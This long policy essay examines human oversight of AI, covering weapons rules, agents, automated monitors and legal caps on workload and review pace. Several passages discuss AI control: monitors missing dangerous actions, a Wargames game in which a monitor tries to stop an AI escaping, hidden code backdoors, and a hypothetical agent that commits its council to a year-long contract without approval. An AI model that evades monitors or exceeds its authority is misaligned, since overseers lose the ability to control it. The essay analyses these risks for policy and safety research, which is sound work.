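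Directive 3000.09 does not guarantee that a human will make every lethal decision. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it allows senior officials to approve such weapons. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the directive maintains this. President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. These statements may describe current practice.

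Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the drafters made the text adaptable to new technology, and that the military will want reliable weapons anyway. The text gives him considerable support. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" can apply to a weapon nobody imagined in 2023, and new algorithms can trigger a new review. But "appropriate" can also become less demanding when attacks speed up, as "commensurate" can in the AI Act. The military's interest in reliability gives less protection when software reliably produces targets faster than people can check them. Horowitz also sees an opportunity for Congress to write the human role in decisions on force into law.

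### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". They would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system" and understand the context in which it operates. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would collect reports of failures and near misses.

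Section 1647 of the Senate bill covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, including decision-support systems. It would sort these systems into two risk tiers, each with its own required level of human judgment. It would also provide for training staff to question and override AI outputs. It would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and, unlike an earlier proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin, would allow no waiver.

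The House version would close the gap by changing the directive. Its section 1524 would require rules for AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the rules would cover systems for planning operations, developing targets and recommending attacks.

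Neither version limits the pace of targeting. Just Security finds that the proposals do not address the consequences of speed and scale, and asks whether operators can exercise independent judgment if they must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure. The department could set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload for each of the Senate's tiers, but the bill does not require it to do so.

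Two of the Senate proposals would produce relevant evidence. Slotkin's would have allowed a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if its error rate did not exceed that of human operators doing similar work. The result of that comparison would depend heavily on the test conditions. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate in snow was only 30 per cent. Today's software is presumably much better, but a system could still outperform people in clear weather and do worse than them in snow. The proposal from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the department study when AI improves or weakens its users' performance. The study could show how many targets an officer can examine before the quality of review falls.

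As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the bill. The two chambers normally negotiate a compromise and vote on it in December or January, so they may still change or remove these provisions.

### Whether an enemy's speed forces delegation

A force that waits for human approval may lose to an enemy whose weapons can find and attack a target in seconds. Versions of this argument recur throughout the US debate. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy discussion must include what adversaries are doing, because US forces will have to respond. In *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, Lee (2026) quotes Hegseth telling senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", including in targeting cycles. According to NSPM-11, competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

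The argument is convincing for defense against incoming missiles, because the enemy determines how much time the defenders have, and they die if they respond too late. It is much weaker when the attacker chooses when to strike, because the attacker can spend another hour checking a building that has stood in the same place for years without losing the target.

Many cases fall in between. A mobile missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, and an opening attack may work best if it hits hundreds of sites before the enemy can disperse its forces. Speed is a military advantage in these cases and may save lives on the attacker's side. But before the operation begins, staff can review most fixed sites and agree on what they must confirm about a launcher before firing.

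Some appeals to speed concern how quickly the military gets equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force, who contrasted "a slow-moving bureaucracy" with the "fast-moving threat" of enemy drones. The military could buy equipment months sooner without giving officers any less time to review targets. Much of NSPM-11 likewise concerns how quickly agencies obtain AI.

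More staff can handle a long list of fixed targets, though not a missile attack, so the number of targets is also a weaker reason for delegation than it first appears. At one hour each, 1,000 targets take 1,000 hours to review, which 167 people could do in a day if each worked six productive hours. At four hours each, the same review would take 667 people. Trained targeting staff are scarce, and the military would need enough of them for the busiest day. But a force whose targeting platform has more than 50,000 users could probably afford them, whereas the benefits office could not afford 4,000 officers.

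Both sides may also end up worse off if each delegates because the other does, since neither gains a lasting advantage in speed and both accept a greater risk of accidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy but warns that AI systems may behave unpredictably outside the conditions they were trained on. Enemies have good reason to create such conditions. A ship's crew facing 20 approaching missiles cannot slow the attack by holding back alone, but the shared risk gives rival states a reason to agree on limits for cases in which neither side needs an answer within seconds.

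## AI agents, and software that oversees software

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone sees a result, so its overseer first has to choose what to check. Suppose a town council asks an agent to buy 300 office chairs for no more than €60,000. The agent can search the web, send emails, open accounts with suppliers, place orders and pay invoices. Over two days it takes 400 actions.

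| Stage | Actions | What the agent does | When the step becomes hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 210 | Reads the catalogues of 80 suppliers and drops 68 of them | When the council orders from somebody else |
| Requests | 12 | Emails the other 12 suppliers for a price | When the emails arrive |
| Comparison | 150 | Compares offers, asks questions, negotiates | When an offer expires |
| Order | 3 | Orders from one supplier | After the 24 hours allowed for cancelling |
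| Payment | 25 | Checks the delivery and the invoice, then pays | When the bank can no longer recall the money |

The agent makes two mistakes. Early in the search it assumes the chairs need a fire certificate, which the council does not require, and drops most suppliers for lacking one. Later it mentions the budget in its emails, and the 12 suppliers all quote just under €60,000.

The order comes after 372 other actions, though a lawyer would probably call it "the decision" because it creates the contract. The search has already determined which suppliers can win, and the emails have largely settled the price. The officer who approves the order sees a suitable chair within budget. The 68 rejected suppliers do not complain, because they never heard about the purchase.

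Buying chairs is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 14 would not apply here. It would apply to an agent that screens job applicants, a task that also involves many small steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not define "agent", and that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

### Approving actions, plans or results

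If the officer spends 30 seconds approving each action, the purchase takes 200 minutes of the officer's time. Twenty such purchases a day would take 67 hours. An officer who read every email would probably notice the budget figure. The fire certificate mistake is harder to catch because it is spread over dozens of steps that each look reasonable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent that manages a research leader's diary. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students, who tend to ask at short notice. Approving every action assumes that harm is visible in a single action and that the reviewer is still paying attention by the 400th action.

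Approving the plan might take five minutes. If the plan listed the fire certificate as a requirement, the officer could bring back 68 suppliers by deleting that one requirement. But a step such as "ask suppliers for prices" doesn't show whether the agent's email would reveal the budget. This method assumes that the plan includes the details that matter and that the agent will follow it.

Checking the result assumes that harm can be dealt with at the end and that a bad process leaves some trace in the outcome. Here the council got 300 decent chairs for €58,000, and neither mistake is visible in that result. Checking results works better for software, because the buyer can run and test the program.

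### How people supervise a coding agent

The best public data come from the AI company Anthropic and mostly concern Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic sells the product, and programmers may not behave like benefits officers or buyers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". That is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. People made 17 per cent of interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing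 too much, and 7 per cent because they had enough help to go on alone.

The same study looked at agents that other companies build on Claude. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. About 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, about three of the council's 400 actions would be irreversible. A purchasing agent probably takes more, since the study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and the council's agent sends 12 emails just to ask for prices. Claude itself made these classifications, one action at a time.

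Claude Code used to ask permission for each command by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Neither figure is conclusive evidence of how carefully users review the agent's work, since most commands are harmless and a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

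In a more informative, controlled test, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, if attention falls that quickly, having a person approve each of the agent's 400 actions would protect the council least at the end, when the agent places orders and pays.

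Many users had already stopped reviewing the agent's actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on most of its subscription plans. The check blocks actions it classes as risky, and the agent then usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

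Anthropic's engineers have far more code to supervise than they did two years ago. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline figure from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its stock-market listing. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the amended prospectus puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 per cent. The daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The Decoder, a news site, had reported a factor of eight for the second quarter, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting code.

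The engineers therefore mainly direct and review. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's research and development under human supervision, and that about 30,000 agents were working there in August. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. The prospectus figures measure how much code Claude writes but don't show how much of it anyone reads.

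### Pausing only the actions that need approval

People stop reviewing partly because each request holds up the whole job. Nannini and colleagues propose a way round this for companies that must comply with Article 14. When an action needs approval, software suspends only the later steps that depend on its output, and the agent carries on with everything else. Once a person has decided, the software checks the suspended steps against the latest information before running them. Nannini and colleagues worry that organisations will otherwise reduce the scope of oversight to avoid the bottleneck.

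The council could hold the 12 emails, the order and the payment for review. An officer who spent five minutes on each of these 14 actions would need 70 minutes instead of 200, and would have a good chance of spotting the budget figure.

Suppose one supplier gives prices only to registered customers. The agent opens an account and accepts the terms, which commit the council to buying all its furniture there for a year. Nobody at the council expected registration to create a contract, so nobody put it on the list of actions to hold, and the software lets it through. The proposal makes it easy to hold an action, but somebody still has to know in advance which actions to hold.

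Nannini and colleagues would go further and calculate how much oversight each action needs from its type and from live data. A credit decision close to the pass mark, for example, would get more attention than a clear one. Such a system might catch the registration if it also read the terms. They say no existing infrastructure calculates oversight this way.

Tracing which steps depend on each other also has a weakness, because it follows only data, and actions can affect each other in the outside world. While the order for new chairs waits for approval, the agent books a firm to take away the old ones on Friday. The booking goes ahead because it uses no data from the order. If the officer rejects the order on Thursday, the firm will still take the old chairs, and the staff will have none.

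### Setting limits before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues put most of the human work before and after the agent's run. The person in charge writes a document stating what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't cover a situation, and when it must hand over to a human. Triggers for a handover can include uncertainty, high stakes, gradual drift and novelty. Afterwards the person inspects what the agent did and revises the document.

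A limit such as "accept no contract terms without approval" would stop the registration, but only if the council had thought to set it and the agent treated ticking a box as accepting terms. The novelty trigger is meant for cases that nobody thought of. But the agent may have opened 50 supplier accounts before, all on harmless terms, so the only new thing this time is a clause on the third page. The trigger works only if the software reads that far and understands what the clause does.

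If that fails too, someone may find the contract during inspection and add a rule against similar ones. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete list in advance, and they rely on this kind of revision. It suits mistakes that do little damage or can be reversed, but the council would still have to buy expensive furniture for a year.

For more serious cases, they say an organisation should hold off using an agent if it cannot yet make the agent follow such limits or inspect what it did. They leave open whether using it anyway would also breach Article 14. Nannini and colleagues take a firmer legal view of one such case, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

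The two proposals work well together because limits set in advance can determine which actions to hold, and selective pausing reduces the burden of holding them. The council would still need a default for actions its rules do not mention. If 5 per cent of actions fall outside the rules and the software holds them all, each purchase produces 20 more requests, and 20 purchases a day produce 400. If the software lets them through, the council has little protection against problems it did not foresee.

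### The argument for automated monitors

The obvious response to all this volume is to have software check the agents. As an argument about oversight law, it runs as follows.

1. Review has to grow with output.
2. Only software can grow that fast.
3. The AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems.
4. So software should check the agents, and people should oversee that software.

Review has to grow with output to catch individual mistakes, but a sample that only tracks the error rate, like the benefits office's daily one, can stay the same size. The argument also assumes that output will grow, but the council could decide to run 20 purchases a day instead of 200.

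The claim that only software can keep up is convincing if every action must be checked. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents needed one minute of human attention an hour, 500 people would have to be on duty at any time, which is expensive but possible. With 45 times as many agents, 22,500 people would be needed. The claim is weaker if only a few actions matter. When 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a person who checks only those can cover 125 times as many tasks as one who checks everything. But the irreversible actions have to be picked out from all the others, and in practice software will do that. Monitoring software is therefore hard to avoid even where people make all the important decisions.

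The Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, but Article 14 is better read as not requiring them to check every output. Nannini and colleagues agree, and think the provider's risk assessment usually determines which actions need approval in advance. An automated monitor can therefore do much of the checking, but a natural person must still oversee the system.

The conclusion also assumes that people can oversee a monitor more easily than they can oversee the agents. This is often true, because a monitor has a narrow job and people can test it with actions they already know to be dangerous. But suppose the council's agents take 8,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 89 per cent, as Anthropic's did in the controlled test, stops about nine. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions, it raises another 80 alarms. An officer who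 reviews every alarm finds that nine in ten are false, and never sees the one dangerous action that the monitor let through. A random check of 100 unflagged actions a day would find such a miss about once every two and a half months.

### Shared errors and lost accountability

Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions will together miss 1 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but 10 per cent if they miss the same ones. An agent and a monitor built on similar models may well make the same errors. If one classifies registering with a supplier as harmless, the other probably will too.

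Anthropic's controlled test gives a rough idea of how often software and people miss the same dangerous commands. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and passed 116. The testers refused six of those 116, whereas about 16 refusals would be expected if the errors were unrelated. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the testers were less likely to catch the commands the software missed. Adding a human reviewer after an automated check may therefore help less than their separate catch rates imply.

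Testing by outsiders helps find such gaps. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the check with simulated attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

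Problems of accountability are harder to fix by testing. If a monitor approves the registration, the council can blame the monitor's supplier, and the supplier can blame the council's settings. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's limits must answer for the harm it does, even without being at fault. By this they mean a duty, distinct from blame, to explain why the limits were reasonable and how closely anyone inspected the results.

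This account works for an officer who wrote the limits and can read the logs. It works less well for one who inherited hundreds of default settings from a supplier and could not explain most of them. It is about moral responsibility and does not determine who pays. Nannini and colleagues want software to record whom it notified about an action, what that person decided and why. If the monitor approved an action on its own, the record would contain no human decision about that action. The nearest human decision would be the choice to use that monitor with those settings.

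### When the monitor is weaker than the agent

A monitor usually has to be cheap enough to run on every action, so it may be less capable than the agent it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much this matters. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and they rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. If an overseer's rating in a game is *d* points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

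1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins one game in 11. But a gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. Engels and colleagues estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability, separately for overseers and opponents, and used these estimates to predict how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable overall.

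| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a sixth who is secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor finds a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

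The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. The table shows results for the number of steps that Engels and colleagues calculated to be best for each game. Success falls further as the gap grows.

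Some of the findings are more encouraging. In every game except Backdoor Code, overseers gained more from extra general ability than their opponents did. Even in Backdoor Code, the more capable models were more likely to produce a working fault but no better at hiding one.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often a monitor would fail in a council or a benefits office. The games are simple, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers measured only single steps, then calculated the results for chains of them. The opponents were also told to win, whereas an agent that wrongly asks for a fire certificate is not trying to beat anyone. The results matter more for an agent that works against its overseers, and they are a reason not to assume that a weaker monitor will be enough in that case.

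The automated check did far better in Anthropic's 2026 tests with dangerous commands and simulated attacks. But these tests measured whether software recognises a dangerous action, and did not vary the gap in ability between monitor and agent. In a third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers tried to hijack agents through material the agents read. With the check switched on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Without it, an average of 0.09 per cent succeeded, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves and the monitor added very little.

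Some controls do not depend on the monitor's ability. Nannini and colleagues argue that a written instruction not to delete files is only a suggestion to a language model, and that restrictions belong in the connections between the agent and other systems. An agent that summarises emails should have access that lets it read them but not send or delete any. The council could have its bank refuse any payment by the agent above €60,000, and this limit would work equally well against a much more capable agent. The limit would not have kept the budget secret, though, because an agent that asks suppliers for prices must be able to write to them.

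## Drafting limits on workload, pace and irreversible action

A bank can enforce the council's €60,000 limit because software can check the amount before the money leaves, but it could not enforce a rule that payments be "appropriate". Most oversight laws use words of that kind, such as "effective" in the AI Act and "appropriate" in US weapons policy, so somebody must decide later what they require.

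### Rules, standards and the cost of finding a number

Legal theorists call a law like the payment limit a rule, and a law requiring "effective oversight" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Either way, someone has to decide how much review is enough, so the choice is largely about who decides and when.

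Rules suit automated decisions better than standards in one respect, because the same question comes up so often. If a proper study of how quickly officers can review benefit claims costs €50,000, a regulator setting a rule can pay for it once and publish a figure. Under a standard, a thousand offices would each need their own study, at a total cost of €50 million, and most would probably guess instead.

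A standard can cover a case that nobody foresaw. A court could find four officers too few for 40,000 claims even if no law mentions either number. But claimants may wait years for such a judgment, since the AI Act's duties for listed uses start only in December 2027. Proving a failure will also be hard. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that in February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have adapted court procedure to problems of evidence about AI.

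A single numerical limit does not suit claims that vary in difficulty. A limit of 40 claims a day per officer would hold up an officer with 40 changes of address and let another rush through 40 disability assessments. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when its content is decided, and lawmakers could set different times in advance for different kinds of claim. But offices would then have a reason to label hard claims as easy ones.

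Regulators of remotely supervised vehicles have adopted or proposed both fixed staffing ratios and case-by-case review. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety officers, at a ratio of officers to vehicles of "no less than 1:3". A company with 600 taxis on the road therefore knows in advance that it needs at least 200 officers on duty. The ratio may become outdated quickly, however. At least one robotaxi company now reports one remote assistant for every 20 vehicles, though an assistant may do less than a safety officer. In the United States, a proposed rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight would have the aviation regulator decide case by case on plans to fly several at once, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

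### Numbers in the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveyed recent US laws and bills that require human review. Their many requirements include "involvement", "oversight" and "meaningful review". The survey mentions no maximum caseload or minimum review time.

The more demanding bills specify how the reviewer must work. California's SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, and Khan reports that it would make reviewers compile their own evidence about a worker. The legislature had sent it to the governor by early September, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would require a qualified person to analyse an insurance claim "independently of any artificial intelligence system" before refusing it. A draft ballot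 initiative filed with the Colorado General Assembly defines meaningful review by the reviewer's authority, information and freedom to depart from the recommendation. Gathering evidence takes time, so a court could infer a minimum review time from the California and Florida bills, though an insurer could still argue that two minutes were enough.

An earlier version of another California bill, SB 1011 on critical infrastructure, addressed pace more directly. It would have barred performance metrics that may pressure workers into accepting a model's recommendations. California already bans quotas that leave warehouse workers no time for meals, rest or the toilet, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 947. A legislature could add "or for the review this law requires" to a provision of that kind.

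Some rules for laboratories and vehicles set numerical limits. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed changing how many slides one person may screen for abnormal cells in a day. The present limit is 80 gynaecological slides, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for an accurate screener. The proposal appears to raise the limit to 100 for everyone and remove the director's option. A screener's work at every laboratory counts towards the limit, and the department's standards also cover screeners who use semi-automated devices.

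California's new rules for driverless vehicles require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. A required response time can indirectly limit caseload, since a company that gets 60 calls at once needs about 60 people free to answer them. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* describes a proposal to require 90 days' notice before layoffs caused by AI, which would give workers time to prepare but wouldn't require anyone to reconsider the layoffs.

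| Text | Number | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| New York proposal, 2026 | 100 slides per screener in 24 hours, with eight hours spent examining them | Caseload |
| California vehicle rules, 2026 | 30 seconds to answer first responders; two minutes to direct a fleet out of an emergency zone | Response time |
| California layoffs bill, 2026 | 90 days' notice | Time before the layoff |
| Chinese trial guidelines, 2023 | At least one remote safety officer for three driverless taxis | Caseload |

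None of these caps the number of decisions about benefits, credit, insurance or jobs that one person may review.

### A capacity clause

A law could state the assumption about review capacity as a condition:

> On any day, a deployer must not issue more decisions that require human review than its reviewers on duty can examine while giving each case at least the minimum time the regulator has set for its type.

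With a minimum of ten minutes, the benefits office's four officers could examine 168 claims a day between them.

US law has limited the workload of people who screen cervical smears for more than 30 years. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the limit to a 1987 newspaper exposé of laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, which allows 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. Within this fixed ceiling, laboratories must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on past accuracy, and reassess it every six months.

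The clause's weak point is the number. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on cytology, told Paxton that the original figures had no scientific backing. She still counted the limits among the main reasons quality had improved since 1988. Before then, some screeners had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Other checks and the tests themselves also changed, so it is hard to know how much the limits contributed.

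A regulator today could base a workload limit on accuracy. Moriarty suggested choosing the share of abnormal slides that screeners should catch, then finding the number of slides per day at which they catch that share. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, similarly proposes that institutions reviewing AI-assisted documents, such as patent offices and courts, compare daily workloads with error rates and set the limit below the point where errors begin to rise. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity.

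New technology has complicated how slides are counted. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a device that selects the parts of a slide a screener should look at, and allowed screeners using it to examine up to 200 slides a day. Laboratories and inspectors counted these slides in different ways until the agency clarified the method in 2010. A slide now counts as half if the screener views only the selected parts, and as one and a half if the screener then examines all of it. If one slide in five needs the full examination, the average slide counts as 0.7, and a screener can examine 142 a day.

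Under this method, a slide uses three times as much of the day's allowance once a screener finds it suspicious. An oversight law that counted a quick approval as half a case and a full review as one and a half would give reviewers the same reason not to look further. Roberson (2012), commenting on the federal rules, pointed out that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening.

A workload limit can also become a target. Federal rules forbid laboratories to use the maximum as a target, but an inspector told Paxton that 95 to 99 per cent of screeners had personal limits set at that maximum. Recommendations in CAP Today put the highest acceptable laboratory average at 70 slides a day, counted the same way.

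Naito would cap the hours reviewers work instead of the number of cases they review. An institution might allow 100 hours of review a week, count a case as finished only after a review of the required depth, and carry unfinished cases over to the next week. Nobody then has to guess how many minutes each case needs. But "required depth" is a standard, and an institution under pressure could lower it.

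### A pace limit

A capacity clause fits offices where a person approves each decision. Where the system acts first and people review afterwards, it can keep acting while the reviews fall behind. A pace limit would stop it:

> If the cases awaiting required review exceed two days' work for the reviewers on duty, the system must stop issuing decisions of that type until the backlog falls below one day's work.

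If half the reviewers are ill, two days' work is half as many cases, and the system stops sooner.

Air traffic control works on the same principle. When more aircraft are due in a controller's airspace than the controller can safely handle, traffic managers delay departures, sometimes at airports hundreds of kilometres away. Passengers lose time, but the aircraft wait safely on the ground.

The comparison does not hold when a system has nowhere safe to wait. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion.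 Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) considers what could happen if hundreds of robotaxis stalled during an earthquake, flood or fire.

The cars all needed help at once, so a staff large enough for an average day was bound to fall behind. Even the Chinese ratio would leave two cars in three waiting if every car called at the same time. Commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. A rule that stops each vehicle separately would not account for the order in which cars need to move.

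China's draft rules of February 2026 for cars that still need a driver ready to take over address part of the problem. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must move out of the way of traffic and stop, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). Software that decides benefit claims is easier to pause, because it can leave existing payments running. If a system cannot pause harmlessly, such as one that sorts emergency calls, the operator needs spare staff or a simpler backup procedure rather than a pace limit.

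### A delay before irreversible acts

Where the harm from a decision may be permanent, a law can postpone its effect:

> A decision that ends or reduces what a person already has takes effect no sooner than 14 days after the deployer notifies that person. A request for review within that time suspends the decision until a reviewer has ruled.

Suppose the benefits office cuts 500 payments a day, each worth €200 a week, and 2 per cent of the cuts are wrong. Continuing each payment for two more weeks costs €400. For each day's cuts, the office therefore pays €196,000 to 490 people who are not entitled to it in order to protect ten who are. That is €19,600 for each of the ten, and an eviction can cost the public and the family more than that. The office may also recover some of the money.

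The office will want an exception for suspected fraud, because a fraudster would also get two more payments. But the drivers in the Amsterdam case lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud, so such an exception would have removed their protection. A narrower exception could let the office act at once, but only after an officer has examined the evidence.

The more serious objection is that a delay protects only people who already have something to lose. It does not help a claimant whose first application the office refuses, and it harms a patient who needs approval for an operation. The law could require interim payments or treatment while the review is pending. That works for a small benefit or a cheap drug, but an insurer cannot undo an expensive operation, so no waiting period protects both sides. Protecting both requires a fast review, which is possible only if reviewers have time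 to spare.

### A ban where oversight cannot work

Lawmakers could also refuse to allow a use until somebody shows that people can oversee it:

> No one may use an automated system for a listed purpose unless the provider has shown that a person can find and correct its errors before they cause serious harm.

This puts the burden of proof on the provider, who knows the system best. Some recent laws and bills go further and prohibit specific uses. Khan describes a 2025 Texas law that forbids using algorithms in denying health benefits, and an Illinois bill that lists nursing tasks AI may not perform, including triage and decisions to discharge a patient. The Chinese guidelines prohibit autonomous vehicles from carrying dangerous freight on roads. Drafters don't have to estimate review time to write a flat prohibition, and it doesn't become outdated when software gets faster.

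It also does not improve the human decisions. The survey's account of the Texas law mentions no limit on how many claims a doctor may decide in a day, so an insurer could comply by having its doctors refuse claims without using software, spending four minutes on each.

The conditional version has a deeper problem, because it would ban some very good systems. No driver can correct automatic emergency braking before the car has stopped or crashed, and a law that banned it on that ground would lead to deaths. The drafter could exempt systems that testing shows to be safer than the alternative. Legality would then depend on safety, and the law would openly allow some systems that nobody can oversee while they act. That seems right for brakes but is much less comfortable for prison sentences, because people disagree about what a correct decision is, and neither testing nor better wording of an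 oversight rule will resolve that disagreement.

### Split companies and idle minutes

An organisation might try to avoid a limit by dividing its work among several companies. This does not help under a capacity clause that applies from the first case, because ten companies with 4,000 claims apiece need as many reviewers in total as one company with 40,000. It does get around a law that exempts anyone making fewer than, say, 5,000 decisions a day. Lawmakers can drop the exemption or add up the volumes of companies under common ownership. Neither remedy suits a market of separate small firms that all use the same software. Counting decisions per software provider would cover those firms, but the provider does not employ the reviewers.

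The companies might also share reviewers and each count the same person's full working day. US laboratory law already addresses this in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities*, which requires screeners to record the slides they examine "for any other employer" and the hours they spend on them. But the inspector who spoke to Paxton had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners exceeding the limit, because working out the hourly rate took a calculator and nobody did it. Case-management software can calculate the rate automatically.

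Penalties also matter. When a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide from that day, so it gains nothing by rushing. SB 947 would impose $500 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. At that rate, a benefits office that left 39,960 decisions unreviewed in one day would owe almost $20 million.

Minimum review times have a different weakness, because a reviewer can open a file, look at a phone for ten minutes and press "approve". Averaging the minimum over the day helps a little, since an officer can spend two minutes on an easy case and 18 on a hard one instead of waiting for the time to pass. Requiring evidence from outside the file, as SB 947 would, leaves a record that an inspector can check. A minimum also removes the employer's reason to rush reviewers, because faster reviews no longer increase the number of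 decisions it may issue. But no time limit can make a bored reviewer think, and extra time does little to help a reviewer who cannot judge the output.

### Slower service and looser rules elsewhere

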